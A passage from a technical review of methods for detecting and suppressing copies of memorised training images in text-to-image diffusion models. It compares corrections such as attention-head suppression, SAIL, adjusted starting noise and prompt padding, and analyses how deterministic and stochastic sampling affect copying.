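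The map shows how strongly the guidance gap curves at each location in the latent. In memorised runs, this curvature rises sharply near the end of sampling and stays in the same places across steps. TACO measures it at the last two of 50 steps, smooths the results along visible edges and averages them. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the resulting regions overlapped hand-checked masks of copied content by 94.2% on average, compared with 92.2% for the best earlier method.

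The map comes from the end of a run, too late to correct that run, so an operator who wants a single image has to generate two. In the experiments, TACO builds the map from a first image and reuses it for ten seeds of the same prompt. This works if the copied content stays in the same place when the seed changes.

TACO can be combined with Jain and colleagues' guidance rule. In the mapped region, it weakens guidance further and adds a push at right angles to the guidance gap. Its evaluation varied the strength of each correction and measured the area covered by the best combinations of low SSCD and high CLIP score. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the map enlarged this area by about 14% when the sampler withheld guidance and by 9% with opposite guidance. When the sampler withheld guidance, only two of the seven settings with the map were better than some setting without it on one measure and no worse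 on the other. For two corrections to the starting noise, the map enlarged the area by about 31% and 13%. Across all the methods tested, TACO added between 0.23 and 0.36 seconds per image, mostly for steering, because the time needed for the map is spread over the ten images.

An operator can also limit a correction to the parts of the network that pass on the memorised prompt, rather than to one region of the image. Text enters Stable Diffusion through cross-attention layers, in which each location in the image draws information from the words of the prompt. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. At each step, GUARD, the method that steers towards a safe alternative, detects unusually high attention to individual words and weakens it.

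*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) selects whole attention heads instead of words. At the first sampling step, the method compares each head's attention map with and without the prompt. A head's score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two maps, so it is high if the prompt greatly changes the head's attention. In memorised runs, a few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers have unusually high scores. Switching off the three highest-scoring heads in each of these layers substantially reduced similarity to the training images, while switching off the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect.

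Switching a head off also removes information that has nothing to do with the copy. The full method therefore removes only one component of its output. Let $H_c$ and $H_\varnothing$ be the head's outputs with and without the prompt, and let $R=H_c-H_\varnothing$. The corrected output is

$$H_c'=H_c-\lambda\,\frac{\langle H_c,R\rangle}{\|R\|^2}\,R ,$$

where $\lambda$ is usually 1. If $H_c=(3,1)$ and $H_\varnothing=(1,1)$, then $R=(2,0)$ and the corrected output is $(0,1)$. The prompt had added 2 to the first number, but the correction subtracts 3. It therefore removes everything along this direction, including what the head would have produced without a prompt.

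On Stable Diffusion 1.4, suppressing three heads in each of the first four layers lowered mean SSCD from 0.512 to 0.158 and the CLIP score from 30.1 to 25.9. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, with four heads per layer, SSCD fell from 0.631 to 0.266 and the CLIP score from 29.5 to 27.3. Extending the correction to all 16 layers of version 1.4 lowered SSCD to 0.069, but the CLIP score fell to 17.4. Limiting the correction to the early layers preserves much of the prompt's influence, though the CLIP score still drops considerably.

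### What the corrections give up

Researchers have tested four of these corrections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 500 known memorised prompts. In each row of the table, the first number comes from the uncorrected sampler in the same study.

| Correction | Mean SSCD | CLIP score | CLIP points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite guidance until the gap falls | 0.551 to 0.261 | 31.4 to 28.7 | 2.7 |
| Stability constraints | 0.519 to 0.074 | 32.3 to 29.0 | 3.3 |
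| GeoSteer-DM | 0.362 to 0.229 | 27.9 to 26.2 | 1.7 |
| Suppressing attention heads | 0.512 to 0.158 | 30.1 to 25.9 | 4.2 |

The stability constraints offer the best trade-off in this table, but the rows are not a controlled comparison. The uncorrected sampler in the GeoSteer-DM study already had a much lower similarity, and that study scored each output by its highest similarity to any of the 500 memorised images. Direct comparisons exist for only some of the methods. Lian and colleagues found that, at equal SSCD, suppressing attention heads gave higher CLIP scores than opposite guidance, but they did not test stability constraints or GeoSteer-DM.

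A lower CLIP score can also result from removing a copied training image, which usually matches its own caption well. The new picture can score lower even if it is a reasonable response to the prompt. Ordinary prompts are more informative because there is no copy to remove. When Jaziri and colleagues applied GeoSteer-DM to 100 such prompts, the CLIP score fell from 26.8 to 25.1. It fell by the same 1.7 points on memorised prompts, so the correction itself appears to weaken the match between image and prompt.

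The methods also differ in their requirements and side effects. Withholding guidance needs only the two predictions that the sampler already computes, but it removes the prompt from the early steps, when the layout forms. Stability constraints need reference measurements for the chosen sampler settings, but almost no extra computation. GeoSteer-DM needs gradients and many more network evaluations, and in the face experiments it sometimes changed the person's identity. Suppressing attention heads requires access to the network's internals. It added little time in Lian and colleagues' test, where 500 images took 1,115 seconds, compared with 1,090 for the older attention method and 5,420 for opposite guidance.

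Combining corrections can suppress copies with less loss of prompt fidelity. In Jaziri and colleagues' test, the older attention method had a copy rate of 13.8% and a CLIP score of 29.5. Adding GeoSteer-DM lowered the copy rate to 3.8% and the CLIP score to 28.1, still slightly above the uncorrected sampler's 27.9. GeoSteer-DM alone did worse than the combination on both measures. The two corrections act on different parts of the computation, so each can remove copies that the other misses.

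How much these drawbacks matter depends on how often the sampler applies a correction unnecessarily. Stability constraints change a run only when two lengths are abnormal at once. GeoSteer-DM corrected every run in the Stable Diffusion tests, and the rule for suppressing attention heads always selects the highest-scoring heads, even if none is unusual. If most requests use ordinary prompts, an operator would need a detector in front of either of the last two methods to avoid lowering prompt fidelity for everyone.

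## Choosing the starting noise or changing the prompt before sampling

An operator can change the starting noise or the prompt before sampling instead of correcting a run midway, and this leaves the sampler unchanged. New starting noise keeps the user's wording intact, while a changed prompt affects every step.

The simplest change is to use another random seed, but this rarely helps with strongly memorised prompts. Wen and colleagues concluded that the starting noise appears irrelevant for such prompts. Two methods from 2025 therefore compute a suitable starting noise instead of relying on chance.

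### SAIL

Jeon and colleagues turned their Hessian-weighted detection signal into a method called sharpness-aware initialisation for latent diffusion (SAIL). Let $s^\Delta$ be the difference between the scores with and without the prompt, which is the guidance gap up to scale and sign, and let $H^\Delta$ be the difference between the two Hessians. SAIL searches for starting noise $x_T$ that minimises

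$$\|H^\Delta(x_T)\,s^\Delta(x_T)\|^2-\alpha\log p_G(x_T),$$

where $p_G$ is the density of standard Gaussian noise. The first term is the detection signal, and the second penalises noise with a low Gaussian density.

The product $H^\Delta s^\Delta$ is the rate at which the score gap changes as the state moves along the gap. SAIL estimates it from two nearby states, which gives the loss

$$L(x_T)=\left\|s^\Delta\!\left(x_T+\delta\,s^\Delta(x_T)\right)-s^\Delta(x_T)\right\|^2+\alpha\|x_T\|^2 .$$

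Gradient descent changes the noise until the loss falls below a threshold, and ordinary sampling starts from the result.

The penalty does not quite keep the noise typical. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 numbers, so its length is almost always close to 128. But the penalty pulls the noise towards all zeros, where the Gaussian density is highest, and no random draw would look like that. Stopping early is what limits the change. The published settings also don't fit the printed formula. With $\alpha=0.05$, the penalty for ordinary noise is about 819, but the thresholds lie between 7.6 and 9. The code presumably scales the penalty differently, for example by leaving out the square.

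Jeon and colleagues justify choosing the starting noise on the grounds that an ODE sampler maps each starting noise to one image. They argue that a run that begins where the density is sharp stays in sharp regions and is more likely to end in a copy, while a run that begins in a smoother region tends to avoid one. The one-to-one map means that the starting noise determines the image, but it doesn't show that a smooth start leads to a smooth end. Different starting points can also lead to images that don't differ noticeably, as they do for memorised prompts. The link between sharpness at the first step and copying in the finished image is therefore an empirical claim.

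The tests of SAIL generated five images for each of 454 memorised prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 202 with version 2.0, using 50 DDIM steps. SAIL gave a better trade-off between SSCD and CLIP score than four other methods: two that randomly alter the prompt, one that optimises the prompt embedding and one that reduces attention to particular words. In the example images, SAIL also keeps prompt details such as celebrities' names and the main objects, which the other methods sometimes lose because they weaken the prompt.

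### Starting noises that leave the basin sooner

Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting Initial Noise to Mitigate Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, dispute the view that the starting noise hardly matters. They sampled memorised prompts without guidance and recorded when the guidance gap dropped, which Jain and colleagues had taken as the sign that a run had left the attraction basin. For the same prompt, the gap dropped at different steps depending on the starting noise. This is compatible with the earlier view if full guidance is applied from the first step, because nearly every random start may then end in the copy, even though some starts are closer to the edge of the basin than others.

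Han and colleagues conjectured that starts with a small guidance gap are closer to the edge. To test this, they reduced the gap and checked whether the drop came earlier. If $g(x)$ is the guidance gap at the first step, their adjustment is

$$\tilde x_T=x_T-\gamma\left[g\!\left(x_T+\rho\,\frac{g(x_T)}{\|g(x_T)\|}\right)-g(x_T)\right].$$

The bracket measures how the gap changes when the state moves a distance $\rho$ in the gap's direction. In one dimension, suppose the gap is half the state, the state is 4, and $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. The gap is 2 at the current state and 2.5 at the shifted state of 5, so the adjustment subtracts 0.5 from the current state. This lowers the state to 3.5 and the gap to 1.75.

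In high dimensions, the bracket points approximately in the direction in which the gap grows fastest if $\rho$ is small. Han and colleagues use $\rho=50$, which is large compared with a noise length of 128, so the evidence for the rule is their measurements rather than this approximation. As they increased $\gamma$ from 0 to 1.5, the initial gap shrank and the drop came earlier for every prompt and starting noise they show. SAIL uses almost the same difference between two gaps, but minimises its length instead of taking a step along it.

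Han and colleagues built two methods on this result. The batch-wise method adjusts all the starting noises in a batch with the same settings, using two updates for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It still withholds guidance at first, but they started guidance between timesteps 900 and 840 of 1,000, rather than between 780 and 720 without the adjustment. This leaves about six more guided steps out of 50. At similar CLIP scores, the adjusted runs had lower SSCD despite the earlier guidance.

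The per-sample method optimises each starting noise separately until its gap falls below a target, then applies guidance from the first step. It checks the gap before changing anything, so a prompt whose gap is already below the target keeps its original noise. After this stronger adjustment, the sharp drop disappeared in the runs that Han and colleagues plotted, and they conjecture that the new starting noise lies outside the basin. They made those plots without guidance, so the finished images are better evidence.

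The study tested both methods by generating ten images per prompt for 500 memorised prompts on version 1.4 and 219 on version 2.0. With a target of 0.9 on version 1.4, mean SSCD was 0.227 and the CLIP score was 26.5. Across five targets, the per-sample method had the best trade-off between SSCD and CLIP score on both models. The batch-wise method performed about as well as reduced attention on version 1.4 and better than the older methods on version 2.0. Its weaker result on version 1.4 is probably due to the shared settings, since the best moment to start guidance varies between runs. The study did not compare either method with SAIL.

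The per-sample result also conflicts with a finding about SAIL. When Jeon and colleagues replaced SAIL's sharpness term with the squared gap, the optimisation did not converge. Han and colleagues minimise the length of the gap directly and report no such problem. They used a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05, so the settings may have caused the earlier failure.

Han and colleagues also examined whether their optimisation makes the noise unusual. They rely on weight decay, which only shrinks the noise, whereas a penalty based on the distribution of noise lengths would favour a length near 128. At their default settings, weight decay shrinks the noise by just 0.01% per update. Increasing the decay twentyfold brought the noise closer to its original distribution and barely changed SSCD and CLIP scores. The small optimisation steps and the stopping rule probably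 do more than weight decay to keep the noise usable.

### Optimising or perturbing the prompt

Wen and colleagues reduce the same gap by changing the prompt embedding, the array of numbers that the text encoder produces from the prompt. They keep the starting noise fixed and adjust the embedding to minimise the length of the gap. The embedding of an empty prompt would reduce the gap to zero but remove the user's request, so the optimisation stops when the length reaches a target value or after ten updates. They adjust the embedding only at the first sampling step because they observed that this also makes the gap smaller at later steps.

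The gradient used in this optimisation also shows which words contribute most to the copying. In the paper's examples, changing the two highest-scoring tokens (words, word fragments or symbols) prevented the copy, while more extensive changes elsewhere in the prompt did not. Some of these trigger tokens are punctuation marks or words that seem trivial, so a user would be unlikely to identify them without help.

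A cruder approach inserts random tokens or a random number into the prompt. It requires no optimisation, but the additions can appear in the picture. Wen and colleagues compared it with their method, which optimises the embedding, on models fine-tuned with 200 images, each repeated 200 times, alongside 120,000 other images. Their method gave higher CLIP scores at similar SSCD.

A later test on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not reproduce this advantage. In the experiment that tested their stability constraints, Huang and colleagues also tried three changes made before sampling:

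| Change before sampling | Copy rate | Mean SSCD | CLIP score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 0.519 | 32.3 | 1.744 |
| Four random tokens | 30.0% | 0.316 | 30.8 | 1.753 |
| Optimised prompt embedding | 46.2% | 0.442 | 31.7 | 2.466 |
| SAIL | 34.8% | 0.394 | 31.8 | 50.469 |

Random tokens prevented more copies but lowered the CLIP score more. The comparison may also favour random tokens, because they were added to every prompt, while the other two methods acted only on runs that their detectors flagged.

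On a fine-tuned version of the model, the same study reports no copies with SAIL, compared with 54.5% without it. This result needs checking because the mean SSCD was 0.394, exactly the same as on the original model. For the mean to be that high with no copies, nearly all of the outputs would have to score fairly close to the threshold of 0.5.

### The padding after the prompt

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, trace much of the copying in version 1.4 to the way its text encoder pads prompts. The encoder always outputs 77 embeddings: one for a start token, one for each token of the prompt, one for an end-of-text token, and padding for the remaining places. In version 1.4, the padding repeats the end-of-text token. CLIP's training optimises only the end-of-text embedding to represent the whole sentence, but the diffusion model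 uses all 77. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore supplies 55 near-duplicates of the end-of-text embedding. The known memorised prompts have at most 38 tokens, so each supplies at least 37 near-duplicates.

To find out which embeddings matter, Kim and No set some of them to zero and compared each new image with the one from the unchanged prompt. Removing the single end-of-text embedding left the image almost the same, with an SSCD similarity of 0.95, whereas removing the padding lowered the score to 0.07. Removing the embeddings of the prompt's own words gave 0.42. The words influence the image mostly through the end-of-text and padding embeddings, which summarise them.

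Their first fix pads the prompt with exclamation marks and sets the end-of-text embedding to zero. The second sets 70% of the padding embeddings to zero. They tested both on 458 prompts that had reproduced a training image with all ten seeds. The SSCD scores again compare each output with the uncorrected image.

| Change | SSCD | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 31 |
| Random number | 0.53 | 31 |
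| Optimised prompt embedding | 0.51 | 32 |
| Reduced attention to particular words | 0.09 | 30 |
| Exclamation marks as padding | 0.14 | 32 |
| The same, with end-of-text set to zero | 0.08 | 31 |
| 70% of padding set to zero | 0.10 | 31 |

On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the first fix lowered the CLIP score only from 35 to 34, so an operator could apply it to every request without a detector. It also restored variety between seeds.

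The full list of 500 prompts was harder, and on it the first fix had an SSCD of 0.39 and a CLIP score of 29, compared with 0.20 and 26 for reduced attention. Kim and No point out that some of these prompts produce copies only with certain seeds, or yield damaged or unrelated pictures. For those prompts, an output that resembles the uncorrected image is not necessarily a copy, so the average of 0.39 does not measure how much memorisation remains.

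Stable Diffusion 2.1 already pads with exclamation marks, and Kim and No argue that this is the main reason it rarely makes exact copies. But its developers also removed duplicates from the training data and changed the text encoder, and the comparison does not separate these causes. Replacing the padding cannot help version 2.1. Of its 219 known memorised prompts, 215 lead to partial copies, which must have another cause.

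### What the changes cost

SAIL takes 50 seconds per image, long enough to generate about 29 images with ordinary sampling. This is surprisingly slow, because Huang and colleagues allowed at most ten updates, each needing four network predictions and their gradients, while an ordinary run makes 100 predictions in under two seconds. SAIL can optimise several candidate noises at once, which might account for some of the extra time, but Huang and colleagues do not explain it.

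Han and colleagues measured much lower overheads for their own methods. Ordinary generation took 1.85 seconds per image, the batch-wise adjustment 2.01 and the per-sample optimisation 2.8. The per-sample method also raised memory use from 3.6 to 9.7 gigabytes, because it differentiates through the network. Prompt-embedding optimisation took 1.98 seconds and used 8.1 gigabytes on the same hardware, although Wen and colleagues reported up to six extra seconds on their own hardware. Random tokens and the padding fixes add practically no overhead.

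### Why a chosen start depends on deterministic sampling

With a deterministic sampler, the operator's choice of starting noise carries through to the finished image, whereas a stochastic sampler gradually replaces that noise. The DDIM update shows how quickly this happens in a simple case, where the denoised estimate is already correct and no longer changes. If the run starts at noise level $\sigma_T$ and takes many small steps to $\sigma$, the share of the noise variance that still comes from the start is

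$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_T}\right)^{2\eta^2}.$$

With $\eta=0$, the share is always 100%. With $\eta=1$, it is 25% once the noise level has halved and 1% once it has fallen to a tenth. With $\eta=0.5$, it is 71% and 32% at those same noise levels.

Most random starts for a strongly memorised prompt lead to the copy, so new random noise can push the run back towards the training image as it replaces the chosen noise. But the starting noise also influences the early denoised estimates, and if these settle on a new picture before much of the noise has been replaced, the run may still avoid the copy. Small values of $\eta$ should do less harm because they replace the noise more slowly.

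This is an inference from the sampling equations, not an experimental result. Jeon and colleagues tested SAIL with DDIM, and Han and colleagues used DDIM and an Euler solver, but neither study measured results with $\eta$ above 0. The effect of changing the prompt should depend less on the sampler, because the altered embedding acts at every step.

### Runs that drift back

A correction made at the start of sampling may not last, even with a deterministic sampler. Huang and colleagues tracked the latent updates of individual runs after adding random tokens or optimising the prompt embedding. In their main example, a prompt for a painted foyer, the run moved back towards the memorised image after the initial change. In two further examples, runs moved towards memorised content within the early steps. The sampler was DDIM without per-step noise, so fresh randomness cannot have caused the drift.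 A gap that is small at the first step can grow later, when the state has changed and the network can still produce the training image.

Huang and colleagues also attribute the high copy rates of SAIL and prompt-embedding optimisation to memorisation that resurfaces after the first step. But their case studies don't include SAIL, and its remaining copies could have other causes. The detector may have missed some runs and left them uncorrected, and ten updates may have been too few to find a suitable starting noise for others.

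## What random noise during sampling can and cannot do

With a stochastic sampler, two runs that pass through the same state can end in different images. An operator who suspects that a run will produce a copy of a training image could therefore return to an earlier state and draw new noise to try for a different result. This works only if enough of the other possible results are original images. Their share depends on the network, the prompt and the noise level at which the operator restarts the run.

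### The deterministic flow and the Langevin term

Karras and colleagues write stochastic sampling as the deterministic flow plus a separate random process. With the noise level $\sigma$ falling during the run, so that $d\sigma$ is negative, a small step is

$$dx=\underbrace{-\sigma\,\nabla_x\log p(x;\sigma)\,d\sigma}_{\text{deterministic flow}}\;\underbrace{-\,\beta\,\sigma^2\,\nabla_x\log p(x;\sigma)\,d\sigma+\sqrt{2\beta}\,\sigma\,d\omega}_{\text{Langevin term}} .$$

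The first part is the ODE that a deterministic sampler follows. The Langevin term pulls the state further along the score and adds Gaussian noise $d\omega$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast the sampler replaces old noise with new noise. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves only the ODE, while $\beta=1/\sigma$ gives the standard reverse SDE, in which the pull along the score is twice as strong as in the ODE. For many small DDIM steps, $\eta$ corresponds to $\beta=\eta^2/\sigma$, so $\eta=1$ gives the standard SDE.

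The extra pull and the new noise in the Langevin term cancel on average. If a model has one training image, and states are scattered around it with variance $\sigma^2$, then as the noise level falls by a small amount $h$, the extra pull reduces the variance by about $2\beta h\sigma^2$ and the new noise raises it by the same amount. In general, the extra pull carries probability up the slope of the density at a rate of $\beta\sigma^2\,p\,\nabla\log p$, which equals $\beta\sigma^2\,\nabla p$, and the new noise spreads probability down the slope at the same rate. The Langevin term therefore keeps replacing the noise in individual states without changing their overall distribution.

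If the score is exact and the steps are small, changing $\beta$ does not affect how often each image appears over many runs. A model that copies training images in 5% of deterministic runs would also copy them in 5% of stochastic runs.

### The same images from different runs

In the example with training points at −1 and +1, a deterministic run from 0.2 at noise level 1 always ends at +1, while an exact stochastic run has a 40% chance of ending at −1. Averaged over all starting noises, both samplers return each point half of the time. The added noise changes which training point a run copies, but every run still produces a copy.

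Random noise can change which of the two points the sampler reaches only while the noised data still has substantial density between them. At noise level 1, the density has a single peak at zero, so the state can drift from one side to the other. At noise level 0.2, the density has two separate peaks and is about 130,000 times lower halfway between them than at either peak. To change the outcome at that stage, random noise would have to carry the state across this low-density region before the noise level falls further.

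The sampler that Karras and colleagues propose makes this easy to calculate. It first adds noise to reach a higher noise level, then takes a deterministic step down from there. They limit the addition so that it at most doubles the noise variance. Suppose an operator applies one such addition, at the limit, to the three-step run from the earlier example and then continues without noise. The run ends at −1 instead of +1 with these probabilities:

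| Noise level at which the operator adds noise | State | Chance of ending at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0.476 | 0.9% |

The same limit applies to an optimal denoiser on real datasets, even though they have many more training images. Dodson and colleagues found that the average largest weight for CIFAR-10 images was already about 0.95 near noise level 2.25. An exact stochastic sampler restarted from such a state would return the highest-weighted training image about 95% of the time, and a different training image otherwise.

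If a prompt has a single training image, an optimal network would produce that image whatever noise the sampler draws, at the start or later. Redrawing the noise can succeed only because trained networks fall short of this optimum.

### When another draw helps

If each continuation from a given state independently ends in a copy with probability $q$, the probability that $k$ redraws all end in copies is $q^k$.

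| Copy probability $q$ | Chance that 10 redraws are all copies | Redraws needed for a 95% chance of an original image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 2,995 |

Redrawing works well against occasional copying but poorly against strong memorisation. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, a network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images without labels produced copies in 9.0% of its outputs, and the rate rose to 99.7% when every image had its own label. At a 9.0% copy rate, ten attempts would almost certainly include an image that was not a copy. At 99.7%, an operator would need about 290 attempts on average to get one, if every label were equally affected.

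That condition matters because an average copy rate can hide large differences between prompts. If half the prompts always produce copies and the other half never do, the copy rate is 50% and would stay there after ten redraws per prompt, whereas the formula with $q=0.5$ predicts 0.1%. Predicting how well redrawing works therefore requires measuring $q$ separately for each prompt, with more than a handful of seeds. Kim and No worked with 458 prompts that had reproduced a training image with all ten seeds. A prompt with $q=0.74$ would still do that about 5% of the time, even though redrawing would work quite well for it.

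The point at which the operator redraws also matters. Returning to the middle of a 50-step run takes 25 steps per attempt instead of 50, but more of the outcome is already settled there. If full restarts have a copy probability of 0.90, getting an original image takes an average of $50/0.10=500$ steps. If continuations from the middle have a copy probability of 0.96, it takes an average of $25/0.04=625$ steps. Redrawing partway saves steps only if it reduces the chance of an original image by a smaller factor than it reduces the steps per attempt.

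Redrawing needs a source of randomness, but the sampler does not have to supply it. With a deterministic sampler, the operator can start again from new noise, as rejection sampling does, or add noise once partway through and continue deterministically. The operator also needs a way to recognise which attempt has succeeded.

### Aimed pushes and random ones

Random noise is a very inefficient way to steer sampling. Jaziri and colleagues compared random and aimed pushes of the same size in their experiment on 5,000 memorised runs of their face model, using deterministic DDIM. They allowed a push before every remaining step, starting ten or five steps before the transition in the Jacobian, at the transition, or five or ten steps after it.

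The limit on each push was between 0.001 and 0.007 per pixel (root mean square), for pixel values spanning a range of 1. Two methods were used to search for pushes that would prevent the copy. One optimised all the remaining pushes together by following the gradient of the distance ratio used in the ratio test. The other optimised them one state at a time. A run counted as an escape if the finished image was not a copy by that test.

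The escape rates given earlier, which fell from 96% to 54% to 7% as the pushes began later, are for optimised pushes with a limit of 0.003. The two search methods agreed on more than 97% of cases, so the decline is probably not due to a weakness in one of them. Random pushes of matched size produced almost no escapes, even early in the run.

The number of dimensions explains much of this difference. In an image of 1,024 pixels, a push of 0.003 per pixel has a total length of 0.096. An aimed push moves the state by that full length in a useful direction, while a random push typically moves it only about 0.003 along that direction, with a sign that varies from step to step. If 50 pushes added up, the aimed ones would move the state by 4.8 in the useful direction and the random ones by about 0.02.

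The escape rates may be too high, because the search optimised the same ratio that decided whether a run had escaped. Some escapes may therefore lie just above the threshold and still resemble the training image. Jaziri and colleagues report that the escapes largely passed a separate check of image quality, but that check does not measure distance from the training data. The rates may also be too low, because a search can miss an escape that exists, so the basin may begin later than the results suggest.

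The random pushes are also much smaller than the noise a real stochastic sampler adds. On this model's noise schedule, a DDPM step of the same length near timestep 300 of 1,000 adds noise of about 0.24 per pixel, roughly 80 times the limit of 0.003. The noise's component in any one direction is also about 0.24, which is more than the full length of an aimed push. The sampler compensates with a stronger pull along the score, so this noise does not simply carry the state away. But the near-total failure of the small random pushes does not show that DDPM noise would also fail.

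The control experiment for GeoSteer-DM, in which turns in random planes barely changed the copy rate, also tested very small changes. A median turn of 4 degrees moves the state by only about 0.003 per pixel near timestep 300. Both experiments are strong evidence that changes in a computed direction have an effect that random changes of equal size do not.

Jaziri and colleagues also ran a test with noise closer to realistic sampling noise. They added one random perturbation with 10% of the length of the current state, or about 0.08 per pixel near timestep 300, and measured the distance between the finished images with and without it. After the transition, memorised runs became much less sensitive to such perturbations. The test did not count how many copies the perturbation prevented, but it supports the conclusion from the two-point example that random changes lose their effect as the run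 proceeds.

### What noise corrects in a trained network

Deterministic and stochastic sampling are no longer equivalent when the score contains errors or the steps are large. Karras and colleagues explain that the Langevin term then helps by pulling the state back towards the distribution it should have at the current noise level. Errors from earlier steps fade as the sampler replaces the old noise. On CIFAR-10, adding noise considerably improved image quality for a network trained with an older method, but any added noise made results worse for their own better-trained network. On the more varied ImageNet data, some noise still helped.

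Adding too much noise damages the images. Karras and colleagues saw images gradually lose detail with every dataset and network they tried, and colours became oversaturated when they added noise at very high or very low noise levels. They suspect that the predictions of real networks are not quite the gradient of any density, so that the two halves of the Langevin term no longer cancel. To limit the damage, they add noise only within a chosen range of noise levels and make it slightly stronger than the theory requires. They had to search for the best settings separately for each model. An operator who adds noise hoping to avoid copies would risk the same loss of image quality.

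Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, study an error that noise can correct. Their data form several well-separated clusters, and they call a sample a hallucination if it lands between two clusters, where there should be almost no data. They assume that from some point in sampling onwards, all other clusters are clearly further away than the nearest two. Under DDIM, which is deterministic, the sample then approaches the line segment between those two clusters exponentially fast and stays close to it. It usually moves along the segment to one of the clusters, but it can get stuck near the midpoint. The noise in DDPM can carry the sample out of that region.

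In an experiment with 25 clusters and 100,000 samples per sampler, DDPM produced far fewer samples between the clusters than DDIM did with the same trained network. The difference remained when both samplers used the same sequence of steps, so skipped steps alone do not explain it. Running a few DDPM steps after DDIM had reached the midpoint region also lowered the error rate.

The theorems assume the exact score, so they cannot by themselves explain a difference in overall rates. With the exact score, the two samplers have the same distribution at each noise level under mild conditions, as Ashiq and colleagues note. Suppose the data form two clusters around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 0.6% of the data then lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and both exact samplers place 0.6% of their samples there. Noise moves some runs out of the middle and leaves others in it. DDPM can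 do better overall only if the noise corrects some other error, such as an inaccurate score or the error from using a finite number of steps.

Their study is not about memorisation, but the mechanism implies that better correction by noise can make a network that has memorised its data copy it more faithfully. If the clusters are individual training images, only the samples between them are not copies. In the two-point example, zero is the only outcome that is not a training point, and a deterministic run reaches it only from a state of exactly zero. Any noise moves the state off zero and lets the run continue to one of the training points.

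Whether this happens in practice depends on what the network has learned at the noise level where the sampler adds noise. The Langevin term pulls the state towards the images that the network's score leads to at that level, which may be a wide range of plausible images or a copy of a training image. Adding noise to an image that is not a copy and denoising it again can even produce a training image.

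A suppression method deliberately moves the state away from where the model would take it, and the Langevin term shrinks this displacement as it would an error. Suppose the denoised estimate stays fixed at a training image, and a push moves the state by 1 at noise level 1. By noise level 0.5, a deterministic sampler has reduced the displacement to 0.5, while with $\eta=1$ the average displacement has fallen to 0.25. A push that changes the denoised estimate can have a lasting effect with either sampler, but it has less time to do so when the sampler also replaces the noise. Corrections applied at every step should be less vulnerable, since they can push the state again whenever it drifts back.

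These arguments do not settle whether real text-to-image models copy more or less often with a stochastic sampler. The theorem by Gu and colleagues covers both kinds of solver, but their experiments do not compare DDPM with DDIM. In the DDPM runs of Kim, Park and colleagues, the guidance gap still identified memorised prompts after the sampler had added fresh noise hundreds of times. This suggests that per-step noise does not make memorised prompts behave like ordinary ones, but a detection score does not measure how often the model copies.

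### A generator without per-step noise that copies less

Removing the per-step noise does not necessarily increase copying either. In *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, Jiang and Zou (2026) trained fast student models from slower teacher models that had memorised some of their training data. In consistency distillation, the teacher takes a small deterministic step from one noisy state to a slightly cleaner one, and the student learns to produce the same clean image from both. The trained student can turn pure noise into a finished image in one step, so there is no intermediate step at which to add noise.

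A student could copy training images less often just because its own images are worse, so Jiang and Zou compared teachers and students with similar FID. They used the ratio test on CIFAR-10 and counted SSCD scores above 0.6 on both datasets. The arrows go from the teacher's copy rate to the student's.

| Training data | Ratio test | SSCD above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3,000 images | 4.88% → 0.01% | 21.68% → 2.83% |
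| CIFAR-10, 4,000 images | 3.73% → 0.01% | 18.31% → 0.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 5.94% → 0.02% | 21.59% → 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 6,000 images | 4.35% → 0.01% | 17.65% → 0.37% |
| ImageNet, 5,000 images | – | 17.40% → 2.67% |
| ImageNet, 7,000 images | – | 30.25% → 2.65% |
| ImageNet, 10,000 images | – | 18.57% → 1.68% |

The students copied far less than the teachers in every setting. SSCD still found copies in up to 2.8% of the students' outputs, although the ratio test detected almost none. The students' copy rates could rise slowly as distillation continued, but they stayed well below the teachers' rates. In a separate test, Jiang and Zou repeated the images of only a few classes. The students copied much less from those classes, and the other classes hardly changed.

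The effect was smaller with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Jiang and Zou fine-tuned the teacher on 200 repeated images plus three to five times as many other photographs, and sampled the student in four steps. With the fewest additional photographs, mean SSCD fell from 0.361 to 0.338 and the highest score from 0.605 to 0.577, while the CLIP score fell from 22.7 to 22.1. The student's most similar output would still count as a copy at the usual threshold of 0.5.

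The students have new weights as well as fewer steps, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the sampler. Jiang and Zou attribute the reduction to the additional training. In a simplified network they analyse mathematically, distillation weakens the features associated with individual training images and preserves those that many images share. The results do show that low copy rates do not require per-step noise, since a generator can make its image in a single deterministic step and still copy much less than the model it learned from.

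### Suppression under deterministic sampling

Most of the suppression methods described above have been tested with deterministic samplers. Where a table entry gives $\eta=0$, "DDIM" means the usual version, which adds no noise at each step.

| Method | Sampler |
|---|---|
| Anti-memorisation guidance (AMG) | DDIM with η = 0 on Stable Diffusion, DDPM on CIFAR-10 |
| ProCreate | DDIM |
| Sparse repellency (SPELL) | Stochastic in the derivation and the published algorithm |
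| CPSample | DDIM |
| Opposite guidance, stability constraints | DDIM with η = 0 |
| GeoSteer-DM | DDIM with η = 0, Euler ODE solver for rectified flow |
| Reduced attention, random tokens, optimised prompt embedding | DDIM with η = 0 |
| SAIL | DDIM with η = 0 |
| Adjusted starting noise | DDIM with η = 0, Euler ODE solver |

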